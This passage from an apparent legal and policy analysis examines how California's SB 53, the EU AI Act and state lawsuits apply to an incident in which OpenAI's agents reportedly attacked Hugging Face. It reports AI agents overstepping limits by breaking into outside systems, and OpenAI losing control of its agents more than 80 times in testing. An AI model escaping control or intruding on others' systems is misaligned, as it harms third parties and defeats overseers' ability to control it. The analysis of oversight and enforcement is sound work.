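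The EU's AI Act requires providers to report a "serious incident", meaning one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The attack does not clearly meet any of these criteria. The last could apply if the agents took personal data, but it was unclear in July whether they had taken any from Hugging Face's customers. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. This requirement fits the attack much better than anything in SB 53. OpenAI could argue that the duty did not extend to its unreleased model, but its released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

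### How a definition works like an opt-out

Under SB 53, a developer that decides an event does not meet the definition can leave it unreported, much as if it had opted out of the duty, though it may not realize it is avoiding one. It need not tell anyone about the decision, and the office has no express power to demand a report if the decision was wrong.

A developer that monitors its models less closely will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. California's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, but the act sets no minimum standard for monitoring. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

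Arnold and Llerena see the same incentive to skimp on risk assessments. They would require developers to report loss of control and model theft even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports for most events. When an urgent report would interfere with fixing the problem, developers could send a short notice first and a fuller account later. They also want regulators to be able to revise the definition of a reportable event, because events that are surprising now may soon be well understood.

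OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company made the request about a month after disclosing the attack.

### What the public can find out

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, which could mean a formal report or a phone call. California has a working channel for reports, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but submissions are confidential. No European report appears to be public either.

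Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how OpenAI had responded or how well its safeguards had worked.

OpenAI later told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The cases show how much outsiders can miss even when journalists, researchers and a state prosecutor are all looking at the same company. They are not 80 violations of SB 53, however, and perhaps none of them was reportable.

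### From allegation to lawsuit

In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first prominent allegation of a breach, claiming that OpenAI had violated its own Preparedness Framework by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action appears to have followed.

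Ambiguity may be a weaker defence than it seems, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to comply with a framework. A court could decide that OpenAI had misread its own framework and fine it even if the mistake was made in good faith. But the state would first have to bring a case, and an unclear promise makes winning less certain. OpenAI has since published a separate, less specific framework for SB 53, so a similar allegation would be harder to prove now.

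The Hugging Face attack drew a much stronger response. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) states that his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, but neither claim seeks SB 53's own penalties. California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It describes the company's tests as a threat to any computer connected to the internet. So one part of the state government believes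 that the attack revealed a danger to the whole public, while another believes that it was not serious enough to require a report. Both can be legally correct because the legal standards differ, but the disagreement suggests that SB 53's threshold is in the wrong place.

The complaint also shows how hard it is to get information from an unwilling company. It alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and published detailed technical reports. No court has yet ruled on either version.

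California wants an injunction, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the penalty as $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost the two named defendants $400,000 in total. But California's courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. If 100,000 customers had been misled, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant. A general consumer law may therefore expose a developer to a far larger fine than the act written for frontier AI.

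The injunction could matter more than either figure, because a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. OpenAI would then have a safety duty that it did not write and could not amend on its own.

The European Commission has had less time to act because its enforcement powers over these models began only after the attack. It does not appear to have announced a fine against any provider. Its power to demand documents could still be useful well before it fines anyone, because it can use that power even if the developer has not decided that an incident was serious.

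### When only one official can sue

Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties. If the Attorney General decides not to, the result for the developer is much the same as a waiver, because it pays no penalty and the people the duty protected cannot object. They may not learn about the decision, since the Attorney General's office declines to discuss possible investigations.

A decision not to sue protects the developer less than a waiver does, because the duty remains and the Attorney General, or a successor, may still sue before the time limit runs out. A settlement gives the developer more certainty. The state gives up its claim, usually in exchange for money or promises, and can't later sue over the same conduct unless the developer breaks the agreement.

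When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta negotiated concessions and ended an investigation that had lasted about a year and a half. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". His complaint 13 months later accuses the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The 2025 agreement mainly concerned OpenAI's charitable assets, and it may have achieved things that are not visible from outside. Still, a promise to prioritise safety is hard to enforce unless somebody has specified what the company must do.

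Letting an enforcer choose its cases has advantages. A developer that leaves one supported language out of a transparency report has broken SB 53, but suing over it would waste public money. If California fined companies for every small departure from their frameworks, the companies would promise less in them. An official can also drop a minor claim in exchange for something more valuable, such as access to test results or an outside review. And a single enforcer can interpret a new law consistently, whereas private plaintiffs might bring weak cases in the hope of a quick settlement, a common complaint about Proposition 65.

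An Attorney General may decline a case for reasons that have little to do with its merits. The office has limited staff, and a frontier developer can afford to fight for years. California also depends heavily on these companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This dependence did not stop Attorney General Bonta from suing OpenAI, but it could make an official more willing to settle.

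Selective enforcement may also discourage candour. OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into outside systems. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Bonta told an audience in September that his team was looking closely at Anthropic too. But if the state sues only the company that discloses the most, others may disclose less. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. California could reduce this problem by suing over what a company concealed rather than what it revealed, and its complaint partly rests on alleged concealment.

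Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, but a district attorney might be able to sue over a breach under California's unfair competition law. That law lets district attorneys, as well as the Attorney General, sue over "unlawful" business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. No court appears to have decided whether such a suit is allowed. The developer's best argument against it would be that the Legislature gave the act's penalties to the Attorney General alone, while the district attorney could point to the act's provision that it does not limit existing remedies.

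Private groups have begun to sue under the same law. In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the dangers of their models. They want court orders rather than damages. Private plaintiffs under this law must generally show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, which is difficult to show for a group whose main concern is a catastrophe that has not happened.
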